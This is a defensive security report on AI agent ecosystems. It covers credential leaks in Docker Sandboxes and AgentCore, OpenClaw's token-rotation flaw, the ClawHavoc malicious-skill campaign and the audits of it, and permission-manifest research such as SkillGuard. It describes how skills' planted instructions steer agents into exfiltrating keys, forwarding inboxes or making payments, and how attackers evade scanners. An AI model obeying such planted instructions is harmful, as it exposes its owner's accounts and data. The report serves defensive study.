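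The earlier edition of Docker's documentation contained signs of the problem. It called a saved approval "only an approval record" and said that its presence authorised the use of the key. The same page said the software would ask for approval again if a kit requested new domains, but it did not do so in Kennedy's test.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, 76 days after introducing it. According to the current documentation, the proxy can send a key only to approved domains, and an approval with no domains grants nothing. Earlier in November, Docker had closed a related gap in version 0.51.0 by no longer substituting custom secrets if the developer had not named a destination for them. Both changes apply the principle of complete mediation at the point where the key leaves the machine.

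By 1 December nobody had reported an attack using the flaw. An attacker needed a developer to approve a malicious kit and then run its update, and the default answer at the approval prompt was no. But 13 built-in integrations used the same code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Keys in Docker Sandboxes are also available to every sandbox by default, so one malicious kit could expose a key that all the developer's agents shared.

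Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), an entry in a security company's database of flaws, gives Docker's severity score as 5.6 out of 10, whereas Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 on the same scale. Docker and Kennedy disagreed about whether the base score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Almost all the harm from a flaw in a broker occurs in that account, so a score that leaves it out is a poor guide to urgency.

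SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review their earlier approvals, and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. Waiting for suspicious activity is too lenient, because Docker's log did not show which connections had carried a key. A developer who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version has good reason to replace the keys that the kit could use, since upgrading stops further leaks but does not invalidate a key that an attacker already has.

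### AgentCore: credentials inside the sandbox

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted platform for agents, can supply credentials to the sandbox. Its Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a small virtual machine, and a customer can attach an execution role, which is a set of permissions for other Amazon services. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that a service inside the machine then provides the role's temporary credentials. Any code in the sandbox that can reach this service can obtain them.

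Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found a way to run such code through AgentCore's software development kit (SDK), the library programmers use to build agents on the platform. The SDK has a helper that installs Python packages in the sandbox. It checked each package name against a list of forbidden characters and put the name in a shell command. The list was incomplete, so a crafted name could add another command, which then ran in the sandbox and could read the role's credentials. AWS fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-12530, in version 1.6.1 of the SDK by replacing the list with a pattern for permitted names.

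The pattern was too permissive, and Garcia bypassed it as well. AWS announced the second repair, version 1.18.1, on 23 July in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) explains that the SDK now also quotes each name so that the shell treats it as text rather than a command. Quoting addresses the cause, whereas the two filters tried to recognise bad input. BeyondTrust published its account in September, two months after the final fix.

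*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the flaws exposed credentials only if an attacker could influence the package name, the application used a vulnerable SDK, and the customer had attached a role. An attacker could influence the name indirectly, for example through a list of required packages in an untrusted repository. The virtual machine's isolation held throughout but did not protect the credentials, because they were available inside the machine. The credentials were temporary, but until they expired an attacker could use them for anything the role permitted. BeyondTrust added that this activity could look like the application's normal work in Amazon's logs.

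AWS tells customers to upgrade and not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the helper. BeyondTrust advises attaching no role if the code does not need Amazon's services, and otherwise attaching one with narrow permissions, which would also limit the harm from future flaws. The credentials stay in the sandbox even after the fix, so an agent that runs its own code there can presumably still request them. An attacker might therefore obtain them through prompt injection without any flaw in the SDK.

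A proxy at the edge of a sandbox has to filter credentials in both directions, because it can also carry them into the sandbox by accident. In April 2026, Daytona, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, learned that requests arriving at a sandbox still contained the credential of the account that had launched it (Daytona, 2026). Code inside could have used that credential to reach the organisation's other sandboxes. Within five hours of the report, Daytona changed its proxy to remove the credential before forwarding requests.

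### How revocation works, and how OpenClaw's failed

Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it expires, and the service that accepts the credential must enforce the revocation. Deleting a GitHub token from the broker stops the agent from using it, but a thief with a copy can keep using it until GitHub refuses the token.

Services check tokens in two main ways. Some look up each token in a central record, so a revoked token fails at its next use. Others issue digitally signed tokens that contain their own permissions and expiry time. Any server can verify such a token without contacting the issuer, which is faster, but a revoked token's signature remains valid, so the token keeps working until it expires unless the server also checks a list of revoked tokens. With a 15-minute lifetime, a revoked token stops working within 15 minutes even without such a list. OpenAI similarly notes that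 brokers can refuse to issue new tokens while those they issued earlier remain valid.

Brokers add their own delay when they store copies of keys. When Docker's proxy fetches a key from a password manager, it keeps the value for 55 minutes by default, so an agent may still be able to use the key for most of an hour after a developer removes it from the password manager. The developer can shorten this period or have the proxy fetch the key for every use. According to the earlier edition of Docker's documentation, changes to a key shared by all sandboxes did not reach running sandboxes, so the developer had to recreate them. Such changes now take effect without a restart.

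OpenClaw had a more serious version of this problem with its gateway tokens. An owner who suspects a token has been stolen can rotate it, which means replacing it so that the old one stops working. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) records that OpenClaw read its authentication settings at startup and did not reread them for each request. If the owner had stored the token behind a SecretRef, OpenClaw's pointer to a secret held elsewhere, and then rotated it, the gateway kept accepting the old token. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.15, and the advisory of 6 May rates it 9.2 out of 10.

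An attacker needed an old token to exploit this, but owners usually rotate a token because someone may have stolen it. The infostealer that Hudson Rock found in February had taken such a token. A victim who responded correctly by rotating it could have seen the new token work and concluded that the thief no longer had access. Restarting the gateway would have made it read the new settings, but the owner had no obvious reason to restart it.

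Docker's proxy and OpenClaw's gateway both relied on an earlier decision when they should have checked the current request. The proxy accepted the developer's past approval of a service without checking where the key was being sent. The gateway kept using the token that had been valid at startup, even after the token changed. A platform can still keep secrets in memory if every rotation updates the stored value and the platform checks each request against it.

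A fresh check on every request does not stop work that has already begun. OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because a stopped task may have passed a valid token to another service, and a task that has lost its credentials may continue with what it has already obtained. Docker Sandboxes can let Claude Code control the developer's Chrome browser, but switching this feature off blocks only new connections, so the developer has to end existing browser sessions separately.

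## How plugins and skills are published, checked and loaded

An installed skill can use any service the agent is allowed to call, whether the agent holds the key or a broker adds it. Checking who publishes a skill and what it contains therefore also protects the owner's accounts. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry for skills and code plugins, held 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, reports more than 37,200 on 26 March, and the registry held 67,453 at the end of May.

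### From upload to the model's context

To publish a skill, an author signs in to ClawHub and uploads a folder. The folder's main file, SKILL.md, has a short description at the top and the instructions below it. ClawHub lists the skill, and a user downloads the folder to the machine where the agent runs.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw loads skill instructions into the model's context at the start of a session. Many other agents use the same file format but load it in stages. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads each skill's description at the start, adds the full instructions when a request matches the description, and runs scripts when the instructions call for them. The description can therefore influence the model even in sessions that never use the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that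 the user approves a skill only once, and its instructions then keep the operator's authority in later sessions.

ClawHub had few checks on skills when the first attacks came. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one. The security company Bitdefender noted criticism that the registry did not analyse uploads automatically. Secure Blink, a security news site, says ClawHub added a way to report bad skills on 2 or 3 February. The table compares the checks in that period with those OpenClaw had described by July 2026.

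| Step | Early February 2026 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | GitHub account more than a week old | Publishing still open, but ClawHub can ban accounts and hold their listings |
| Upload | No automatic analysis | Scanners and a model-based verdict |
| Public listing | User reports, from about 3 February | User reports, audit results and a card describing each skill |
| Download | No block on known malware, no signature | Block on skills judged malicious; signatures proposed in June |
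| Files on the user's disk | Outside tools only, such as one from the security company Koi | A command that shows the registry's card for a skill |
| Loading into the context | None: the runtime trusts the text | None: an installed plugin has the same trust as local code |

OpenClaw said in June that every skill passes the audit before publication. However, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists a "Pending" status for releases whose audit has not finished, so users may be able to see some releases before ClawHub reaches a verdict.

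### Harm without harmful code

An ordinary software package does harm through its code, which a scanner can search for dangerous functions. A skill can also do harm through its text, by directing a model that already has tools and credentials. Most skills contain little besides text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw and NVIDIA staff, found code files in only 10 per cent of the 67,453 skills it examined. About 80 per cent had no bundled files besides SKILL.md.

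Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found two skills that carried out financial schemes without malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks and brokerages. Before each answer, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. Letssendit had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. In both cases, the agent made ordinary web requests and payments of the kind its owner might have wanted.

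A few skills alter the agent itself. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found 12 that targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. One of their examples, project-init, added an entry to Claude Code's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill would presumably not remove the entry, which is outside the skill's folder.

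Li and colleagues compare skills with two earlier ways of extending a model. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and had to pass a review before being listed. MCP servers also declare their tools and the tools' arguments, but they need no review before publication. Skills need no review either, and their format does not bind them to any declaration of what they will do.

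A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the advertised task justifies each instruction. Reading a credential file is normal for a skill that connects a mailbox. One skill on ClawHub, rankaj, was advertised as a weather tool but read OpenClaw's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address.

### ClawHavoc and the audits

Koi discovered Rankaj in the first full audit of ClawHub, on 1 and 2 February 2026. The researcher Oren Yomtov had his own OpenClaw agent examine all 2,857 skills and then checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 appeared to come from one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools, automatic updaters and misspelled versions of ClawHub's own software. Almost all had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program that was actually malware.

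By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from 12 to 8 per cent. Bitdefender's automatic checker found almost 900, which the company described as nearly 20 per cent of all packages. That implies a registry of about 4,500 skills, so Bitdefender probably counted earlier in February, before Koi's second count. VPN Central reports that the Chinese security company Antiy had found 1,184 by 5 February, 677 of them from a single account. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's despite being earlier, so the two companies must have counted differently.

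*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications. It identified 49 as likely malicious, far fewer than the 341 Koi found in a sample of nearly the same size. ClawHub may already have removed many of the campaign's skills, or the study may have missed many of them. The study also reports that 92.4 per cent of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it is unclear which skills it describes.

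Audits also define "malicious" differently. *ClawdPwned* lists buy-anything, the shopping skill that collects card numbers in the chat, as malicious, whereas Snyk treated it as the work of a careless author. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, but critical security problems in 13.4 per cent of the skills, about seven times as many.

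In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the strictest definition of a malicious skill, which required both observed harmful behaviour and signs of intent. They collected 98,380 skills from two other registries and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in containers with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 157 as malicious. This method produces few false positives, but it misses any skill that matches no pattern or behaves well during the test.

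| Audit | Date of the data | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (other registries) | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first count | 1–2 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender | February 2026 | about 4,500 (implied) | almost 900 | nearly 20% |
| Koi, second count | 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
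| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (two registries) | early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The low share in May reflects removals, growth and a different method. Koc and colleagues used the registry's automatic verdicts, which no person had checked. These verdicts labelled another 25,504 skills "suspicious".

All these totals depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. Two accounts published 81 per cent of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and 86 per cent of the skills used a fake prerequisite. A script can easily upload a hundred copies of one skill, so the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of how many attackers or victims there are. Installations would measure harm better, although attackers can inflate those too. Li and colleagues cite a campaign of malicious skills that reached more than 1.7 million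 installations during July 2026, so the problem did not end with ClawHavoc.

### The fake finance skill

Koi's list of ClawHavoc skills includes 24 whose names begin with "yahoo-finance". Someone who installed one to look up share prices would learn that it needed a helper program, either from the skill's page or from the agent. On a Mac, the instructions led the user to paste a command into the terminal that installed a password stealer. On Windows, they led to an archive that antivirus scanners could not read because it was password-protected.

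OpenClaw's command rules apply to what the agent runs, but in this attack the user ran the malware. Suwansathit and colleagues cite a malicious skill that bypassed the platform's command checks in the same way, by working entirely through the text in the model's context. An agent with shell access might also install the helper itself. A command check could then block the installation, but by default OpenClaw doesn't require approval.

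### Malware scanning

OpenClaw responded to the campaign in February by sending skills to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packed each skill into an archive, calculated its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes), and checked whether VirusTotal already had a result for it. If not, ClawHub uploaded the archive, and a Google model summarised what the skill's code and instructions did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scan daily because antivirus companies may not recognise a malicious file until later.

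Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal and other scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had a language model write most of the malicious skills, covering every type of attack, and kept only those that worked when an agent ran them in a sandbox. The rest were mainly the 703 from ClawHub.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, full test | Malicious skills caught, ClawHub sample | False alarms on harmless skills |
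|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (model-based) | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (model-based) | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (model-based) | 98.4% | at least 92% | 23.4% |

VirusTotal's two detection rates differ so much because ClawHub's attackers mostly delivered conventional malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of the skills that did this, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. The higher rate may also be inflated, since antivirus companies had time to learn about the ClawHavoc files before the test. On the other hand, the researchers list VirusTotal as a multi-engine scan, so their figures may leave out the Google model's analysis.

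The very low false-alarm rate may not hold on ClawHub. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4 per cent of the skills that the registry later judged clean.

Attackers have also found ways around the scan. Unit 42 identified five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, including the two financial schemes. Two others, published on 17 May, used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver new malware. ClawHub's audit passed one and had no verdict on the other. The fifth, omnicogg, hid its malicious command at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners. VirusTotal rated it clean, and it was still available in mid-May although another security company had exposed it in March. A registry can prevent this by refusing any file too large to scan, which is the fail-safe default. OpenClaw deleted all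 five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

### Model-based review

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, which antivirus engines cannot do. This explains the model-based scanners' higher detection rates, but also their false alarms, because harmless skills also install programs and request tokens. False alarms matter more on a registry, where few skills are malicious, than in a balanced test. If 206 of ClawHub's 67,453 skills are malicious and Sentry's rates hold there, Sentry would catch about 203 of them and flag about 15,750 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 80 would be correct. The scanners in the test used small, inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better.

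Under an arrangement announced in June, ClawHub now uses an OpenAI agent to classify skills as clean, suspicious or malicious. The agent reviews the output of VirusTotal, of ClawHub's own search for dangerous code patterns, and of SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers. It also takes into account the publisher's history and where the skill came from.

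The scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that only 468 skills had flags from all three, and that 82 per cent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the registry but only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, whereas VirusTotal flagged 150 of them. These figures are not detection rates, because the reviewing model received the scanners' results before it gave its verdict. Fifty of the malicious skills had no scanner flags, and the verdict on them was based on other information, such as the publisher's record.

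OpenClaw has not published an error rate for the combined review, and researchers cannot calculate one from the dataset because it contains no human judgements. An attacker may also try to influence the reviewing model's verdict by including an instruction in the skill's text, which the model reads. The registry labelled 38 per cent of its skills suspicious in May, and users who see warnings that often may soon ignore them.

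### Publisher checks, signatures and pinned versions

Publisher verification would make it harder to return after a ban. An account that only has to be a week old is easy to replace, but an attacker with hundreds of skills under one verified identity would lose them all at once. No study has measured this effect on ClawHub. Verification also establishes only who wrote a skill. Koc and colleagues describe a television remote control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer that could also accept commands through Telegram, without clear access control or adequate disclosure. They considered it a genuine tool, but the registry rated it suspicious.

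A digital signature lets the user's software confirm that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. *ClawdPwned* recommends such integrity checks, along with permission manifests. ClawHub's June 2026 design included signing as a proposal, but OpenClaw had not yet built it. Signatures would protect users if someone broke into the registry or altered a download, but they would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers published their own skills and could have signed them.

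Pinning means that the installation records an exact version, ideally by its hash, and rejects anything else until the user approves a change. It protects against a harmless skill that becomes malicious in an update, as in the attack on Docker's kits. But a pinned skill is only as safe as the version the user first accepted, and pinning also delays security fixes. Pinning doesn't cover material the skill fetches while running. The publisher of money-radar could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list on the server, without touching the installed files. Some ClawHavoc skills linked to a text-sharing site, where the attackers could replace the malicious command.

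### Private registries

A company can run its own registry and let its agents install skills only from there. This is an allowlist, so a new malicious skill on ClawHub cannot reach the agents until an employee approves it. The protection depends on how well employees review skills, and nobody has published detection rates for these reviews. Unit 42 advises checking the publisher, reading every line of a skill's files and, once the skill runs, comparing its network connections with its documentation.

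Reading every skill on ClawHub is impractical, but a company can read the few dozen it might need, and an individual owner can read each skill before installing it. The median SKILL.md among clean skills has about 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages. Reviewers should open the raw file, because comments and invisible characters can hide instructions from someone who looks only at the formatted page. They should be especially suspicious of a skill that requires a separate download, since they cannot judge that program from the skill's text.

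## Declaring and enforcing what each plugin may do

A skill that passes review still runs with all the powers of the agent that loads it. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which the research group Cato CTRL built a skill disguised as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran the ransomware MedusaLocker, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal output. The user had approved an image converter, but that approval did not limit the skill to converting images. Li and colleagues call this mismatch between what the user approves and what the skill can do the "consent gap". The gap remains even if the skill's author later changes its text.

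Per-plugin permissions are meant to close this gap. Each plugin lists what it needs, someone grants it, and the platform blocks everything else.

### Three plugin designs compared

ChatGPT plugins ran on their providers' servers, so they could not reach the user's files, but a provider could still misuse any text its plugin received. Users switched a plugin on for one conversation at a time. The design could not express a procedure with many steps, and few developers or users adopted it. OpenAI shut it down in April 2024.

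A local MCP server is a program on the user's own machine, often with all the user's access. It declares its tools and their arguments so that the agent can call them, but not which files or networks it will access. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a server that offers to search files but also runs shell commands, which the protocol cannot detect. ChatGPT's current plugins also use MCP servers, and OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* leaves much of the work of restricting them to their developers. It tells developers to request only the scopes they need and to check those scopes on every tool call. It also warns that only the hosting environment limits a server's network access.

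How isolated a skill is depends on the runtime. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full access in Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes. An author can list the tools a skill needs in an optional field, but the specification does not require runtimes to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, does not read it. Li and colleagues consider an unenforced list worse than no list, because a user may rely on a restriction that has no effect.

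| | ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) | Local MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Provider's server | User's machine | Wherever the agent runs, often the user's machine |
| What isolates it | Separate machine | Nothing, unless the operator adds a sandbox | Depends on the runtime |
| Declared scope | Permitted web requests, binding | Tools and arguments, but not the resources behind them | Optional tool list, which some runtimes ignore |
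| What the user grants | Use in one conversation | Depends on the agent's software | Everything the agent can do, in all sessions |

Li and colleagues rate the oldest design, which confines a plugin to its provider's server, as the safest on every security property they compare. Returning to it would sacrifice most of what people want from an agent, since such a plugin cannot sort files on a laptop. A sandbox helps, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether it is restrictive enough if the skill never had to declare what access it needs.

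### The permission manifest

A permission manifest is a file that declares what a plugin may do. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one for skills, modelled on Android, where every app declares the permissions it wants. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and says whether to allow it, ask the user or deny it. Constraints can narrow an entry, for example to the working folder. In the paper's own test on 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP, the manifest's vocabulary covered all but one of the 1,408 resources that the skills' instructions mentioned.

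The operator sets default permissions for every session, the skill's author requests permissions in the manifest, and the user decides the cases marked for confirmation. The user can allow an action once, allow it for the session, or refuse. Approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving one file operation in the working folder does not grant access to the rest of the disk.

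SkillGuard checks permissions before every tool call using hooks, which let an outside program inspect an action before the agent platform carries it out. The check therefore works even when the model has accepted a malicious instruction. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all have such hooks, and SkillGuard needs no changes to their code.

### SkillGuard in one invocation

Suppose a user asks an agent to edit a Word document and the agent loads a skill called docx. SkillGuard adds the permissions in the skill's manifest to the session. The agent then asks to read a reference file included with the skill. SkillGuard maps this tool call to the file-reading capability, finds that capability in the session's list, and allows the call.

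An attacker has added a step to the skill's instructions that tells the agent to run a supposed backup script after editing. The script uploads the document to the attacker's server. The agent requests a shell command to run it. The skill is allowed to use the shell, so checking for shell access alone would not stop the command. Because a shell command can do almost anything, SkillGuard has a second, read-only agent examine the command and the script and list the capabilities they require. The list includes posting data to the web, which the manifest does not declare, so SkillGuard blocks the command before it starts. It also blocks a command if this analysis fails.

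Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SkillInject, a public set of skills with planted instructions. Each case had two versions, one in which the instruction blended in and one in which it was obvious. Three agents ran the cases with and without SkillGuard. The table's attack results combine both versions. Its task completion results cover only the version that blended in and exclude cases in which the attack was destructive.

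| Agent and model | Successful attacks, of 100 | Tasks completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 → 45 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 s |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 → 10 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 3 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 s |

Across all three agents, successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 in 300 runs. The success rate fell from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent for attacks that blended in, and from 36.7 to 18.0 per cent for obvious ones. Only Codex lost useful work, failing a fifth of the tasks it had previously completed, probably because some manifests omitted permissions it needed for the way it worked. Token use rose by 24.7 per cent on average. Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop when SkillGuard refused an action, whereas the other two tried other approaches.

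The test understates the protection in one respect, since the researchers approved every confirmation that a manifest required, and a real user might have refused some. But it also overstates the protection, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills, so the attacker could change a skill but not its permissions. The people behind ClawHavoc would have written their own manifests, and a fake finance skill could plausibly request network access. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the manifests contain 171 permissions at an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 different skills.

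### A formal model of capabilities

Bhardwaj reduces the permission check to a rule precise enough for mathematical proof. A capability is a pair (r, ℓ) of a resource type and an access level. There are eight resource types: filesystem, network, environment, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database. The levels are in ascending order:

NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

Each level includes those below it, and ADMIN adds the power to grant access to others. A skill declares a set D of (resource, level) pairs. The platform permits an action that requires the capability (r, ℓ) only if D contains a pair (r, ℓ′) with ℓ ≤ ℓ′. A skill that calls another skill can pass on no more authority than it holds itself, so authority never increases along a chain of calls.

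For example, a calendar skill that reads and creates appointments through a web service declares D = {(network, WRITE)}. If someone tampers with the skill's instructions and the agent tries to read the owner's SSH keys, the platform refuses, because reading a file requires (filesystem, READ) and D has no filesystem pair.

Now suppose the skill can also import appointments from a file on disk. Its author adds (filesystem, READ), and the platform now permits the same attempt to read the keys, because the permission model treats all files as one resource. The skill's network permission then allows it to send the keys away. SkillGuard's constraints can limit access to one folder, which would allow the import but block the attempt to read the keys. Shell access causes a similar problem. Bhardwaj's example of a shell command requires only (shell, WRITE), but a shell command can print a key file,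 so checking only that pair would miss the read.

Bhardwaj proves two results about confinement that rest on different assumptions. One concerns SkillFortify, a tool that examines a skill before installation. It infers the capabilities a skill needs from patterns in its content, so that a web address implies at least (network, READ) and a shell command implies (shell, WRITE). The theorem is that if the inferred set lies within the declared set, no operation in the skill's code exceeds the declaration. This assumes that the patterns cover every relevant behaviour, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that they are incomplete and may miss code that builds an address or command while running. The proof also works through the constructs of a programming language, whereas most skills are prose, whose effects depend on the model that reads it. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify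 raised no false alarms, but its published score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones.

The other theorem covers a skill while it runs. It assumes a sandbox with no ambient authority, capabilities that nobody can forge, and a check on every action. Under these assumptions, confinement follows almost directly from the rule. SkillFortify's first version does not include such a sandbox, so the theorem is a specification for one that somebody else would have to build. In practice the operating system has to enforce much of it, because a check on tool calls does not cover what a script does after it starts.

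### Plugins that ask for too much

Neither system flags a plugin that requests more permissions than it needs. A skill that declares ADMIN for all eight resources satisfies Bhardwaj's rule no matter what it does. Authors have reason to request extra permissions, because a plugin breaks if it lacks one it needs and they face no penalty for requesting too many.

Android has had similar problems with app permissions. In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Berkeley examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not use, often because the documentation confused developers. At the time, Android showed users the whole list at installation. Since 2015 it has asked about sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, which makes each request easier to judge but does not stop an app from asking. Excess permissions are also common elsewhere. *Towards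 Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

An operator can limit which capabilities plugins may have. Bhardwaj's installer takes a list of allowed capabilities from the operator and refuses any skill version that requires others, even if it declares them accurately. This works well for an agent with a narrow job. On a general assistant, the plugins together will need almost every capability, so the operator has to allow almost all of them.

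*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a skill needs by generating tasks for it, checking whether each request authorises what the skill does, and running the skill again without the doubtful action. An action counts as excess if the request did not authorise it or the task succeeds without it. One skill, deep-work, draws a chart of the user's working sessions. When asked for a chart of the last seven days, it also instructed the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the history of typed commands. The study found excess actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6 per cent. The researchers then rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them, which removed 88.56 per cent of the excess actions in the test. The agents still completed every legitimate task.

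Declaring each tool's privileges can help the model choose between tools, as well as help the platform enforce limits. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites earlier work on eleven models, which often chose a more powerful tool than necessary, especially after a failure. In the paper's experiments, labelling each tool with its privilege reduced premature choices of more powerful tools on every model that made them at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but a model can ignore both, so they can supplement enforcement but not replace it.

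### Permissions that are too broad

Even an honest, minimal manifest can permit an attack. In one of the SkillInject cases that got past SkillGuard, a planted instruction made an email skill forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding needs the same two permissions as ordinary sending, and the skill had declared both. Another instruction made the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which required only permission to edit it.

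Pan and colleagues propose adding permitted domains to network permissions, which would stop the docx skill from uploading to an unknown server. It would probably not stop the forwarding, because the legitimate and malicious messages go through the same mail service. A rule would have to examine the recipient, which is a job for checks on individual commands. No permission would catch the altered document, because the harm is in its text.

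Wu and colleagues explain why a fixed manifest can't solve this by itself. They describe a skill that analyses a code repository and sends its report to an outside address. Sending the report is correct if the user asked to share it but excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own machine, so the limit has to depend on the request. Their rewritten skills attempt to set limits this way, and the task tokens that OpenAI recommends to companies do something similar for credentials.

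### Google's Dialogflow CX

Hosted platforms also define permissions for the people who build agents, and these can be too broad in the same way. Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots. They write playbooks, which set out how a conversation should go and can contain Code Blocks, pieces of Python that Google runs. *Rogue Agent*, published by the data security company Varonis on 7 July 2026, explains how the right to edit one agent's playbooks gave control over other agents in the same project.

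Google's dialogflow.playbooks.update permission let its holder edit the playbook that scripts an agent's conversations. Because playbooks can contain code, in Code Blocks, it also let the holder run arbitrary Python on Google's servers. An administrator could limit the permission to a single agent, but all the agents in a project that used Code Blocks shared one execution environment, and code running there could overwrite the program that ran all their Code Blocks. An attacker who replaced that program could read live conversations with the other agents and make them send messages, such as a request to enter a password again. The replacement stayed in place even if the attacker then restored the original playbook, and the customer's logs did not record it.

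The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needed the edit permission first, so the attacker would most realistically have been a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June, about seven months after the report. Neither company knows of an attack. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis recommends reviewing past playbook changes. A review seems worthwhile, given how little the logs recorded.

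Splitting the permission into one for text and one for code would have let fewer people attempt this, but it would not have protected the other agents from a developer with a legitimate right to write code. Protecting them required separate environments, because limiting a permission to one agent does not protect the others if that agent's code can alter a program they all use. Unit 42 describes a related weakness in Vertex AI Agent Engine, another Google service, where the researchers compromised a single service agent and exploited its broad default permissions.

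### Harmless plugins in dangerous combinations

A plugin that can read files but has no network access cannot steal a document on its own, and neither can a plugin that has network access but cannot read files. But an agent that has loaded both can use the first to read the document and the second to send it out.

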